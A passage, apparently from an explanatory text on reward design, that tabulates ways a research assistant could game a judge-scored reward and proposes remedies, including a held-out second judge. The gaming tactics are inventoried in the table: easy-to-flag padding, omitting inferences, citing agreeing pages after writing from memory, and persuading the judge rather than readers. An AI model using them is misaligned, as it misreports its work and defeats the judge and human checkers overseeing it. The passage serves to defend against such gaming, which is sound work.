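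| Way to game the reward | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Add forecasts that are easy to flag, such as "nobody can know this before 2040" | Let extra claims lower the score but never raise it |
| Leave out inferences, which are the hardest claims to label | Include at least one inference among the required points |
| Write a claim from memory, then open a page that agrees and call the claim "stated" | Change a fact in some of the training pages and check that the report follows the page or reports the conflict |
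| Write claims that persuade the judge but not a careful reader | Have people with full access to the sources check a sample, and retrain the judge on its mistakes |

The hardest problem to fix is the assistant learning to fool the judge that scores it in training, because people can check only a small sample and may be fooled too. Alongside these human checks, the developer should keep a second judge that plays no part in training. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the assistant is probably learning to fool the training judge.

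Even if both judges' scores rise, readers may not benefit. To find out, a developer could train one assistant with this reward and another with a citation reward alone, then compare how well readers with limited time find the errors in each assistant's reports.
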